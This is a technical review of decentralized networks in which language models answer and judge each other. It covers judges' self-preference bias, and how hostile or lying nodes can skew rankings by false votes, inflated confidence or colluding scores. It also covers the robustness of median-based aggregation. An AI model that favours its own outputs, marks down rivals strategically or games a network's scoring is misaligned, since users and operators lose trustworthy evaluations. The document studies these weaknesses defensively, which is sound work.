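Two nodes with different owners and roles can still run the same base model, so one copy of a model may judge what another copy wrote. Five of the nine models that Jo and Park list for generators in their test are versions of Qwen3, as are two of the eight they list for honest evaluators. They did not check whether this overlap affected the scores.

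Evaluators often show self-preference, which *Play Favorites* (2025) defines as systematically scoring one's own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even when evaluators judged whether answers met specific requirements that a program could check, such as those in coding tasks. When an answer failed a requirement, some evaluators were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. For example, an evaluator that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would wrongly pass more than 30% of its own.

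On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective requirements, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several evaluators reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Jo and Park's example, a 10-point shift in most evaluators' scores could have changed the winner.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop evaluators from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every evaluator ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside evaluators did, including those whose answers rarely came first. Concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. DecentLLMs labels answers with an agent number instead of a model name, which this evidence suggests is weak protection.

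Evaluators also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each evaluator judged answers from a smaller or larger model in its family, but never its own. Differences in answer quality distort a direct test of whether evaluators prefer their own family to other families. Qwen looked very biased on that test and Yi not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

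Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different evaluators treated the same answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of their comparisons when Yi judged and 42.1% when the others did, counting a draw as half a win. All four model families scored higher when judging their own answers, with gains ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. This advantage remained when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality, though the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the answers.

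Familiarity may be part of the reason. Evaluators found text from their own family easier to predict, assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, but Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not establish a cause.

Evaluators' preference for related models is sometimes small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger Gemma and Llama models judged feedback written by smaller models from their own families. The smaller models' win rates were only 3.80% and 2.63% higher, respectively, than with other evaluators.

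### Bias or honest error

An evaluator may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by subtracting an independent quality score from the score a model gives itself. This doesn't explain why an evaluator would prefer its own answer when that answer is wrong. It may recognise something familiar in the text, or it may lack the knowledge to identify the correct answer.

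In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by asking an evaluator to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the evaluator favours itself, it should choose its own wrong answer more often than the substitute.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this baseline, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary less often than another model's. But some bias remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, about 19 percentage points more often than it chose the substitute's. That figure comes from only 50 questions, though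 other large Qwen models showed the same pattern. The overall findings also held when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the evaluator, so agreement about the answer does not explain all of the remaining bias.

This is a strong objection to the larger estimates of self-preference, but it resolves only part of the problem for a network. An evaluator that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones will pass bad answers whichever model wrote them, and separating the roles does not fix that. The objection also applies less directly to Awuni and colleagues' result, because they compared several evaluators' judgments of the same answers. Their method does not show whether related models favour the same writing style or make the same errors, but in both cases the evaluator scores answers from its own family higher than other evaluators do.

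Robust aggregation protects against evaluators' bias towards related models only when the biased evaluators are a minority. If five of nine evaluators run the same popular model and each adds five points to answers from that model, the median can rise by as much as five points, even though all nine are honest. A generator's owner could exploit this without bribing anyone by running the most common model among the evaluators.

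The natural remedy is to choose evaluators from different model families than the generators. This requires reliable information about which model each node runs, and even then it might not be enough. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how an evaluator can favour a model from another family because that model was trained on text from models related to the evaluator and picked up that text's style, format and wording.

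## Networks in which every agent both answers and judges

In a network with fixed roles, evaluators don't contribute answers. Several designs use them for this too by giving every agent both jobs. If 16 machines are split evenly between the roles, the network gets eight answers, each judged by eight evaluators. If every machine does both jobs, it gets 16 answers, each judged by the other 15 machines. This takes more computation, and every evaluator judges answers that compete with its own.

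### Fortytwo: ranking answers in pairs

In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe a network built by their employer. Each node answers the prompt and then compares pairs of other nodes' answers. For each pair, it picks the better answer and explains why in 50 to 100 tokens. With *N* answers, a node makes up to 3*N* comparisons. Software picks the pairs at random, using the latest state of a blockchain and the node's identifier, so a node can't choose which answers it judges. Nodes sign their answers, and the network rejects any comparison in which a node judges its own answer.

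Comparing answers in pairs avoids the mix of strict and lenient scoring seen in DecentLLMs, because evaluators who only pick the better answer don't need a common scale. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is, or whether both answers are bad.

Fortytwo turns the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives each answer *i* a positive strength π(i) and assumes that an evaluator prefers *i* to *j* with probability

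P(i over j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

An answer with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. The network looks for the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable. In Fortytwo's version, these are the strengths that maximise

Σ R(a) · log P(winner over loser),

where the sum runs over all comparisons and R(a) is the reputation of the node that made each one. A comparison by a node with twice the reputation counts twice as much. A node's reputation rises when its comparisons agree with the final ranking and when its own answers win. The model also copes with circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by finding the strengths that fit them best.

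Larin and colleagues argue that nodes that both answer and judge have more reason to judge carefully than separate evaluators do, because accurate comparisons raise their reputation and later earnings. But this incentive comes from the payment rule, so a network can also give it to separate evaluators by paying them for accuracy.

### What the ranking adds to a vote

The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The nodes ran three open models: GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B. Larin and colleagues report 35 nodes in total, though their counts for the three models add up to 36. Fortytwo answered 85.90% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.69% for a majority vote using the same set of models, a difference of about 34 questions. Jo and Park's test of DecentLLMs did not include this comparison.

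In one published example, a ranking gives a better answer than a majority vote. A glove falls from a car on a bridge over a flowing river, and the question is where the glove will be an hour later. The majority answer is more than 5 km downstream, but the ranking selects the answer that the glove landed on the bridge and stayed there.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Larin and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

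| Version | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% | – |
| Every node's comparisons count equally | 83.2% | 1.7 |
| A single model does the ranking | 82.4% | 2.5 |
| No written reasons | 79.6% | 5.3 |
| All nodes use one temperature setting | 75.8% | 9.1 |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so the last row shows the effect of less varied answers. The paper gives that loss as 10.1 points, which is the difference from the headline result of about 85.9%, not from the 84.9% in its table. It doesn't explain why the two results for the full system differ.

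With the first two changes, the system answered only about three and five fewer questions correctly, which could easily be chance. Even with a single model doing the ranking, the system beat the majority vote by almost 14 points. Most of the advantage over voting therefore seems to come from comparing the answers, and a separate group of evaluators could do that too.

The tables don't give the accuracy of the three models on their own, so they don't show how much the network improved on its best member. The same paper gives 85.00% for a single GPT-5 Thinking model and 87.70% for Grok 4.

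### Fortytwo's robustness and cost

Larin and colleagues report that "prompt injection" reduced accuracy by only 0.12 points. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, but their test added irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as one about a hungry cat on a roof, and included no hostile instructions. In the published example, it also changed the option labels from A, B, C and D to Z, X, C and V. A hostile generator would more likely put instructions to the evaluators in its answer, and the paper reports no test of that.

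The Fortytwo paper compares its network's 0.12-point drop in accuracy with an average drop of 6.20 points for five single models. The accuracies in its table give an average drop of about 5.6 points, and GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.20 points each. Fortytwo's nodes ran none of these five models, so the three models in the network might have ignored the text about the cat just as well without any ranking.

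In a separate test, some nodes submitted random or hostile rankings. Larin and colleagues conclude that reputation weights let the network tolerate more than the classical limit of one-third Byzantine nodes. But they describe performance as usable, meaning above 70% accuracy, with up to 30% of such nodes, which is less than a third. An accuracy of 70% is barely better than what plain majority vote achieved with no attackers. The classical limit also concerns whether honest nodes can agree on one result, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

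Producing one answer with 35 nodes takes about 40 times as much compute as using a single model. Writing the answers takes 35 times the single model's compute, and ranking them takes another 5.05 times. The overhead of two to five times also given in the paper covers only the ranking.

Even the 5.05 figure depends on a more efficient way of choosing pairs, which the paper mentions but does not describe. Larin and colleagues assume that a ranking is on average 5% as long as an answer. If a ranking means one comparison, 5.05 covers about 101 comparisons, or three per node. The method they describe allows up to 105 comparisons per node, or 3,675 in total, which at the same rate would together be as long as 184 answers.

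### Why a ban on judging one's own answer is not enough

Larin and colleagues write that nodes "cannot directly influence their own ranking" because they can't compare their own answers with others. Nodes can still influence it indirectly by marking down their rivals.

Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, each judge every pair that doesn't include their own answer. C prefers A's answer to B's, and D prefers B's to A's. Otherwise the honest votes all follow the order A, B, C, D. The right-hand column shows what happens if B lies once, by voting for C over A:

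| Pair | Evaluators | Honest votes | Votes after B's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C, D | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| A against C | B, D | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| A against D | B, C | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| B against C | A, D | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| B against D | A, C | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| C against D | A, B | 2–0 | 2–0 |

With honest votes, A and B tie on five wins out of six. After the lie, A has four wins and B still has five, so B takes first place.

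The Bradley–Terry model gives the same result. With every node weighted equally, the votes after the lie give strengths of about 2.1 for B, 1 for A and 0.5 for C, while D, which never wins, gets zero. A and B are still tied in their direct comparison. The model puts B ahead because B beat C twice and A beat C only once, and A missed the other win because of B's own vote. The rule is therefore not impartial in the sense used in the previous section.

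Fortytwo does penalise the lie, because B's vote for C over A disagrees with the final ranking. Only two of B's three comparisons now count as accurate. But if the network breaks ties at random, the lie also raises B's chance of winning from one half to certainty. Fortytwo gives a weight α to accurate comparisons and 1 − α to winning answers when it calculates reputation. On average, the lie increases B's reputation if

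(1 − α)/2 > α/3,

which is true whenever α is below 0.6. The paper doesn't say what α is. It does say that nodes have no incentive to vote strategically, and this example shows that the claim is false for at least some settings.

In a network of 35 nodes, a single false vote would matter much less, and B would have to guess which rival was closest. The problem is most serious when several answers are nearly equal or many nodes mark down their rivals.

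Fortytwo also tries to detect collusion by recording how often each node ranks another in the top half. It reduces a node's weight when this rate exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. B's lie wouldn't trigger the check, because B marked down a rival and didn't promote an ally, but honest evaluations could. Suppose one of 35 nodes writes such good answers that another always ranks it in the top half. The rate is then 100%, well above the threshold of about 62%, and the published formula cuts the good node's weight to about 2%, even with the mildest penalty in the suggested range.

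If a model prefers its own writing, banning nodes from judging their own answers removes only a small part of that bias when many nodes run the same model. Seventeen of the nodes in the test ran GPT-OSS 120B, so each of them could still judge answers from 16 others running that model.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Other designs have no ranking step. The agents show each other their answers, and each agent decides whether to change its own.

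In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (AAAI, 2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues use confidence to decide which agents should change their answers. In their protocol, CP-WBFT, each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The network returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

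The experiments used two measures of confidence. The first was the model's own answer when asked how sure it was. The second was a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. In a network of seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine, the probe raised average accuracy from 14.29% to 100% when every agent could communicate with every other. The result was the same on school maths problems and on a test of whether models respond appropriately to requests that may be unsafe. Asking the model for its confidence worked less well, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% on maths and from about 26% to 30% on the safety test.

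The six "Byzantine" agents out of seven were weaker models that followed the protocol, so the result is not evidence that the network can tolerate six attackers, which would far exceed the classical limit. In the maths test that asked for confidence, the seven agents' average accuracy was 70% before they communicated. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right at least 65% of the time on average, which is unlikely for attackers.

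Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. The results show that, under those conditions, confidence can indicate which model is better.

A real attacker would lie about its confidence. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and one hostile agent gives a wrong answer with 1.00. If the honest agents can see the wrong answer, they all adopt it because the attacker claims to be more confident. Even if they kept their own answer, the wrong one would win because its average confidence is higher. The hidden-state probe doesn't solve this in an open network, where the attacker owns the machine and can report false internal activity.

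### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues replace the sender's confidence with the receiver's own judgement in Self-Anchored Consensus, a protocol that appears in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Each agent assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are unreliable and proceeds as follows:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives. The instructions tell it to solve the problem independently before giving a score.
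3. It looks at the neighbours' answers that scored lower than its own and discards the worst of them, up to *F*.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.
5. It scores its new answer and repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

A hostile agent gains nothing by claiming to be confident, because no other agent uses the claim. Unlike DecentLLMs, the protocol also works when some agents aren't directly connected to each other. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two groups with no agents in common, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding *F* messages then can't split the network into isolated parts.

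The main tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one, with six rounds of exchange. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the weak agents with two more hostile ones. The table gives the strong agents' average accuracy before and after communication, with every agent connected to every other:

| Questions | Strong model | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
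| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

The right-hand column shows how much damage false confidence can do. Self-Anchored Consensus avoids the collapse, but it does more to protect strong agents than to improve them. Weak agents benefited more, and their MATH-500 scores rose from 42% to 55%.

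On HMMT-25, a set of competition maths problems, six rounds of exchange lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 100% to 93.3%. Four of the seven agents were honest, and all four had every answer right before they communicated, so a majority vote at that point would have been correct every time with no further model calls.

The attack was also easy to resist. The hostile agents sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions and claimed full confidence in them. This was a severe test for CP-WBFT but a mild one for a protocol that reads the answers and ignores the stated confidence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. Without separate evaluators, an agent's belief in its own answer affects which criticism it sees.

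Each agent ends the protocol with its own final answer, so the network still needs a way to choose one for the user. A majority vote would again require matching free-text answers, which is difficult.

It also takes many model calls. Lee and colleagues put the total at *n*(1 + 2*T*) for *n* agents and *T* rounds, which is 91 for seven agents and six rounds. This assumes that an agent scores all the answers it receives in one call, although the published scoring prompt has room for only one answer. With a separate call for each score, the total would be about 350. Seven generators and seven evaluators in a DecentLLMs-style network would need 14 calls if each evaluator scored all the answers in one call, or 56 if it scored each answer separately.

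### When agents cannot agree

Talking until everyone agrees may also take a long time. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a much simpler task than answering a question. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

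Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no hostile agents ended in valid agreement. Of the two models, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failed runs ended without agreement because the group ran out of time.

Merely warning the agents that some of them might be hostile also made agreement harder. Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time without the warning and 59.1% with it. Adding real hostile agents reduced success further, mostly by preventing agreement. They rarely led the group to a false result, but Berdoz and colleagues did not let them send different messages to different agents, which would have made them more dangerous.

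Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that filtering out extreme numbers helps agents agree. They used a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, software removed the highest and lowest few, with the cutoff equal to the number of hostile agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when the cutoff was higher than the number of hostile agents. With the cutoff fixed at six, all ten trials succeeded with zero, two or four hostile agents, while unfiltered groups succeeded in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials respectively.

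These hostile agents had instructions to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

Neither game needs a language model to reach agreement. If all agents receive the same list of numbers, each can pick the middle one, and they will agree after one exchange. DecentLLMs and Fortytwo likewise make the final choice with a fixed calculation, so these stalemates are evidence against open-ended discussion, not against having agents both answer and judge.

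Results from small models of two families playing a number game may also be a poor guide to how stronger models would handle a question with a right answer. A good argument can persuade an agent to change its answer to such a question, but in the game no argument can make one number a better choice than another.

### Comparing the designs

The published results can't show whether separate evaluators work better than agents that both answer and judge. Larin and colleagues compare Fortytwo with voting and single models, Lee and colleagues compare their protocol with CP-WBFT, and Jo and Park compare DecentLLMs with simulated leader-based protocols. None of these comparisons tests separate and combined roles with the same models, questions and attackers. A fair test would also need to give both designs the same number of model calls, because 16 machines that each do two jobs use more computing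 power than 16 that each do one.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) combines the two approaches by letting agents challenge one another's outputs and adding a separate inspector to review and correct messages. The paper reports recovering up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made, but this figure doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the inspector. An open network would also need a way to choose who runs the inspector, because a hostile operator could alter every message the inspector reviewed.

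## Combining scores so that a few evaluators cannot decide the result

Once a network like DecentLLMs has collected its evaluators' scores, the aggregation rule determines how much damage a dishonest score can do.

### One score per answer

Suppose *n* evaluators give an answer the scores x(1), …, x(*n*), sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is

[x(1) + … + x(*n*)] / *n*.

An evaluator that lowers its score by 50 points lowers the mean by 50/*n*, whatever the others do. The trimmed mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest scores and averages the rest:

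[x(*k*+1) + … + x(*n*−*k*)] / (*n* − 2*k*).

The median is the middle score, x((*n*+1)/2), or the average of the two middle scores if *n* is even. It equals a trimmed mean that drops as many scores as possible from each end.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses the median of five evaluators' scores to rate how harmful a medical answer is. If one evaluator gives 0.6 and the other four give about 0.1, the mean is nearly 0.2, but the median stays at about 0.1.

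The paper overstates what this guarantees, though. It claims that with two unreliable evaluators, the result equals the median of the three reliable scores. Suppose the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and both unreliable evaluators give 1. The median of all five scores is 0.5, while the median of the reliable scores is 0.2. A large enough minority of unreliable evaluators can push the median to either end of the range of reliable scores, but not outside it.

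Honest evaluators can also produce extreme scores by accident. In the same system, if the software can't read a model's output after several retries, it records a zero for every kind of harm. This didn't happen in the reported runs.

Simulations of open networks also favour the more resistant rules. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) studies a scheme that pays agents according to combined quality scores. When some evaluators were unreliable or malicious, the median and the trimmed mean tracked an independent measure of quality better than the mean did. (The paper also tests weights that the network learns over time, which a later section covers.)

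### Several scores per answer

In DecentLLMs, each evaluator scores an answer on five criteria. The network could add up each evaluator's five scores and take the median of the totals. It could also combine the evaluators' score vectors into a single vector, using either of two common medians, and then add up its five entries.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median on each criterion separately. The geometric median is the point *z* that minimises

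‖*z* − *v*₁‖ + … + ‖*z* − *v*ₙ‖,

where *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ are the evaluators' vectors and ‖*z* − *v*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each criterion. With only one criterion, both are the same as the plain median.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ a lot when there are several criteria. Suppose three evaluators mark an answer on three criteria, and each gives 20 on a different criterion and 0 on the other two. The coordinate-wise median is 0 on every criterion, so the answer totals 0, even though every evaluator gave it a total of 20. The geometric median is 6.67 on each criterion, which adds up to 20. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median always lies within the convex hull of the votes, meaning that it is some weighted average of them, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric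 Median* (2021) explains.

The same paper finds the coordinate-wise median harder to manipulate. With one criterion, an evaluator can't bring the median closer to its own opinion by misreporting it. If its opinion is above the median, a higher score changes nothing, and a much lower one can only move the median further away. The geometric median lacks this property when there are several criteria.

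### Weiszfeld's iteration

To approximate the geometric median, DecentLLMs uses a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts from the mean and repeatedly computes a new weighted average of the vectors, in which each vector's weight is 1 divided by its distance *d* from the current point:

new *z* = (*v*₁/*d*₁ + … + *v*ₙ/*d*ₙ) / (1/*d*₁ + … + 1/*d*ₙ).

Distant vectors therefore count for less. Suppose two honest evaluators give an answer (16, 12) and (12, 16) on two criteria, and a hostile one gives it (0, 0). The steps are:

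| Step | Current point | Distance to each honest vector | Distance to the hostile vector | Hostile share of the next average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (mean) | (9.33, 9.33) | 7.18 | 13.20 | 21% |
| 1 | (11.01, 11.01) | 5.09 | 15.57 | 14% |
| 2 | (12.03, 12.03) | 3.97 | 17.02 | 10% |
| 3 | (12.54, 12.54) | 3.50 | 17.73 | 9% |
| 4 | (12.74, 12.74) | 3.34 | 18.02 | 8% |
| Limit | (12.85, 12.85) | 3.27 | 18.17 | 8% |

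If the current point lands on one of the vectors, the distance is zero and the division fails, so practical versions set a small minimum distance. Jo and Park stop after 1,000 steps or when the result settles to within 0.00001. With a few evaluators, the calculation takes almost no time compared with a single call to a language model.

Both honest evaluators gave a total of 28. Adding up the final vector gives 25.7 for the geometric median, 24 for the coordinate-wise median and 18.7 for the mean. Taking the median of the three evaluators' totals gives 28, which is better than any of these results. This works well here because the honest evaluators disagree about the criteria but agree on the total.

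### Direction matters more than distance

The hostile evaluator in this example could have had the same effect on the geometric median without giving zeros. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that the geometric median stays where it is when a vote moves directly away from it, or directly towards it without passing it. If the hostile evaluator gives (6, 6) instead of (0, 0), the mean rises from 9.33 to 11.33 on each criterion, but the geometric median stays at (12.85, 12.85). A vote that looks merely strict can therefore distort the geometric median as much as an absurd one, and a filter that catches only extreme scores won't stop it.

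With the geometric median, a milder hostile vote can sometimes lower the total more than all zeros would. Suppose the honest evaluators give (12, 10) and (16, 10). If the hostile evaluator gives (0, 0), the geometric median is (12, 10), with a total of 22. If it gives (8, 0), the total falls to 21.9. The difference is tiny, but it means that testing with all-zero votes may not show the geometric median's worst case. For the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the median of totals, all zeros are always the worst case, because lowering a mark can never raise the result. Jo and Park's hostile evaluators gave only full marks and zeros, so cleverer ones might have needed fewer votes to win.

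### The breakdown point

The usual measure of a rule's resistance is its breakdown point, the smallest corrupted share of inputs that can move the output without limit. For *n* evaluators, the breakdown points are:

| Rule | Breakdown point | With 9 evaluators | With 15 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/*n* | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping *k* at each end | (*k* + 1)/*n* | 3 if *k* = 2 | 3 if *k* = 2 |
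| Median | *n*/2 rounded up, divided by *n* | 5 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | same as the median | 5 | 8 |
| Geometric median | same as the median | 5 | 8 |

The last two columns give the number of corrupted evaluators needed to break each method. A trimmed mean breaks once there are more hostile scores at one end than it drops, so unlike the medians, it requires a guess at how many to expect. Dropping too few scores leaves hostile ones in the average, and dropping too many loses the benefit of averaging the honest ones.

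No sensible rule for combining scores can withstand collusion by more than about half of the evaluators. A colluding majority can submit exactly the scores that an honest majority would have given to a different answer, and it is then impossible to identify the honest group from the scores alone.

Jo and Park chose the geometric median over Krum and Bulyan, two rules from research on training neural networks across many machines. By their formulas, the geometric median tolerates seven hostile evaluators out of 15, Krum tolerates six, and Bulyan tolerates three. Jo and Park don't compare the geometric median with the median of totals or with the coordinate-wise median, which has the same breakdown point and is easier to compute.

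### How far the geometric median can move before it breaks

The breakdown point shows when the error becomes unlimited, but the error can be large well before that. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved a limit on it. If a share of at least 1 − α of the vectors lies within a distance *r* of the true score, and α is less than one half, the geometric median lies within

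*r* × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the true score, wherever the other vectors are.

The proof compares how the honest and hostile vectors affect the total distance. Suppose the geometric median is at a distance *D* from the true score, and *D* is greater than *r*. From there, all the honest vectors lie within a cone around the direction of the true score, with a half-angle γ given by sin γ = *r*/*D*. A small step towards the true score shortens the distance to each honest vector by at least cos γ times the step, and lengthens the distance to each hostile vector by at most the whole step. If (1 − α) cos γ is greater than α, the step reduces the total distance, so the starting point can't have been the geometric median. The distance *D* can therefore be no greater than its value when cos γ = α/(1 − α), and solving for *D* gives the formula.

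Hostile evaluators can reach this limit without submitting extreme scores. If the honest vectors lie around the edge of the cone, hostile evaluators only need to vote for the farthest point.

To see what this means for DecentLLMs, suppose every honest evaluator is off by a little over two marks out of 20 on each criterion. Its vector is then about 5 from the true score, so *r* = 5. With five criteria, an error of *e* in the vector can change the total by up to √5 × *e*:

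| Hostile share | Factor | Largest error in the vector | Largest error in the total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 1/3 | 1.15 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| 6/14 | 1.51 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| 7/15 | 2.07 | 10.3 | 23.1 |

Hostile evaluators can push one answer down and another up at the same time. If seven of 15 evaluators are hostile, the formula guarantees the better answer a win only if its true total leads by more than 46 points. If a third are hostile, a lead of 26 points is enough.

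The median of the totals has a better guarantee than the coordinate-wise median. Each honest total is within 11.2 points of the true total, and a hostile minority can't move the median outside the range of honest totals, so the median is off by at most 11.2 points even if seven of the 15 evaluators are hostile. With seven hostile evaluators, the coordinate-wise median can be off by up to 25 points, but only if at least five honest evaluators each make their whole error on a different criterion.

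With random errors, the coordinate-wise median looks better than the geometric median for DecentLLMs, which has five criteria. Minsker compares the two medians on a related problem, estimating an average from noisy data by splitting the data into groups. The geometric median has the better guarantee only with 165 or more criteria at 90% confidence, and almost 16,000 at 99% confidence.

DecentLLMs ranks answers by a single number, so it isn't clear why it needs the geometric median, which is a median of vectors. The geometric median makes more sense when the network is also meant to report a credible score for each criterion.

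### RoPoLL: robust rules on real evaluators' scores

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) of Amazon Web Services tested the geometric median on scores from real language models in *RoPoLL*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. Thirteen open models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters scored answers from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five criteria, UltraFeedback has GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and HelpSteer 3 has a single human preference score from −4 to 4.

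The researchers formed four panels of three models each. They chose this size because models tend to share errors, which a later section covers, so a fourth member added little. They then replaced randomly chosen evaluators' scores, at rates from 0% to 50%, with four kinds of corrupted score:

- zeros on every criterion, which is what the software records when it can't read a model's output
- inverted scores, so that a good answer gets a low score and a bad one a high score
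- a random choice between the lowest and highest mark on each criterion
- scores far outside the scale

Each rule's error is measured as the root-mean-square error, the square root of its average squared difference from the reference ratings. The main result comes from HelpSteer 2, with 30% of the scores replaced by either the lowest or the highest mark, chosen at random. A panel of small models totalling 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, but 30% of its scores were also replaced, and there were no other evaluators' scores to offset them.

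The geometric median cost little when nothing was corrupted. Its error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically only 0.9% higher.

Acharya and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced scores with the reference rating plus random noise. The mean did slightly better in this control, as theory predicts. But all the rules became *more* accurate as they replaced more scores, which suggests that the noisy replacements were better than the models' own scores. The control is therefore weak evidence of how the rules cope with evaluators that are honest but imprecise.

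### Little advantage over the coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median matched the geometric median on three of the four kinds of corruption, all except the random choice of lowest or highest marks. The two rules are identical on HelpSteer 3, which has only one criterion, so any difference between them must come from the other two benchmarks.

Acharya and colleagues give the example of an answer whose true score is (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupted evaluator that gives it (0, 5). Each mark is possible on its own, so they argue that a rule that checks one criterion at a time won't detect the corruption. But a median can limit the effect of a corrupted score without detecting it. If three honest evaluators give (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), the coordinate-wise median of all four vectors is (2.45, 2.55), which is within 0.05 of the true score on each criterion.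 The problem becomes serious only when corrupted scores are more common or the honest evaluators disagree more.

*RoPoLL* (2026), another version of the paper, also considers a trimmed mean for vectors, which drops the vectors farthest from the ordinary mean. This method has a weakness that trimming at both ends avoids. Suppose five honest evaluators give 15 on one criterion and two hostile ones give 0 and 10. The 0 pulls the mean down to 12.1, which is closer to 10 than to 15, so dropping the two farthest scores removes the 0 and one honest score but keeps the 10. If scores had no limits, two hostile evaluators could move the result as far as they liked this way, however many scores the rule dropped.

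### When corrupted scores agree with each other

For zeros and inverted scores, even the advantage over the mean was small or absent. Acharya and colleagues call the difference negligible because it stayed within 0.3 in either direction, but a difference of 0.3 would exceed their main reported gain of 0.27.

The small panels probably explain much of this. At a corruption rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores are corrupted 21.6% of the time, and a median isn't robust when most of the scores are corrupted. If two corrupted evaluators give all zeros, the geometric median is zero on every criterion, while the mean is a third of the honest score.

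Suppose a panel has three evaluators, and each score independently has a 30% chance of being corrupted to zero and otherwise equals the true score. The root-mean-square error is then 40% of the true score for the mean and 46% for the geometric median. The mean has the lower error whenever the chance of corruption is above one in six.

Random scores do less damage because two corrupted evaluators rarely give the same ones. Colluding evaluators in an open network would agree on their scores, so the results with zeros are a better guide to their effect than the headline result.

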